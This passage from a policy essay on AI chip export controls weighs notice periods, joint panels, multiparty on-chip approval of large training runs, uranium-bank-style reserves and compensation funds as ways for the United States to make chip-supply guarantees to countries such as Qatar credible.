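A supplier could make its promise of chip access more credible by giving up some of its freedom to refuse that access. In Clayton and colleagues' model, this kind of commitment can increase a dominant country's power, even though it limits what the country can do later.

The simplest step is a notice period. If the United States had to give Qatar a year's warning before stopping deliveries, Qatar could use the time to find other suppliers. If QAI's 100,000 chips arrive evenly until the end of 2028, QAI would receive about 48,000 more during that year, after Washington had lost confidence in it. Even if they were only as fast as H100s, those chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a third of the computation used to train Grok 4. That would probably be acceptable under an export control aimed at China, but not under a treaty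 with a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

An exception for proven violations would reduce the risk. But if the United States alone decided what counts as proof, the notice period would protect Qatar only from cut-offs that US officials admitted were political.

A joint panel of suppliers and buyers could decide instead. O'Keefe supports procedures that restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", though he mainly means the countries that coordinate export controls. A panel would be slower than BIS, and some members might protect friendly countries that broke the rules. It would also depend on continued American support. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court since 2017, leaving it unable to hear cases since 2019.

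Belfield's proposed on-chip features include a more radical form of joint decision-making, in which chips could block a very large training run until several parties had approved it cryptographically. Belfield mentions this as a way to discourage diversion. But if buyer states held some of the keys, American companies would need foreign approval for their own largest runs, so the rule would bind the supplier as well as the buyers. It is hard to imagine the US government agreeing to that while it is trying to stay ahead of China.

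Guaranteed supply has a precedent in nuclear fuel. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which countries that comply with its safeguards can buy if politics interrupts their normal supply. Stored uranium stays usable, but stockpiled AI chips would be out of date within a few years. A reserve of computing time in several countries' data centres would stay current, but the buyer would have to trust those countries not to cut off access.

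Compensation may be more practical. The United States could put money into a fund it does not control, which would pay a buyer if Washington cut it off without the panel finding a violation. BIS could still stop any shipment immediately. In the smaller country's case, a payment of $1 billion would reduce the loss from a refusal from $4 billion to $3 billion, so switching would be worthwhile only if the chance of refusal were above 33%, rather than 25%. The guarantee would cost little if the United States seldom refused shipments, but it would have to cover many buyers at once if Washington changed its policy towards a whole region.

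All these remedies separate refusals that enforce the agreed terms from refusals for other reasons. A supplier could still punish a country that let smugglers through, but it would have to stop using chip access to win investment or settle tariff disputes. American presidents have so far shown little interest in giving up those uses.
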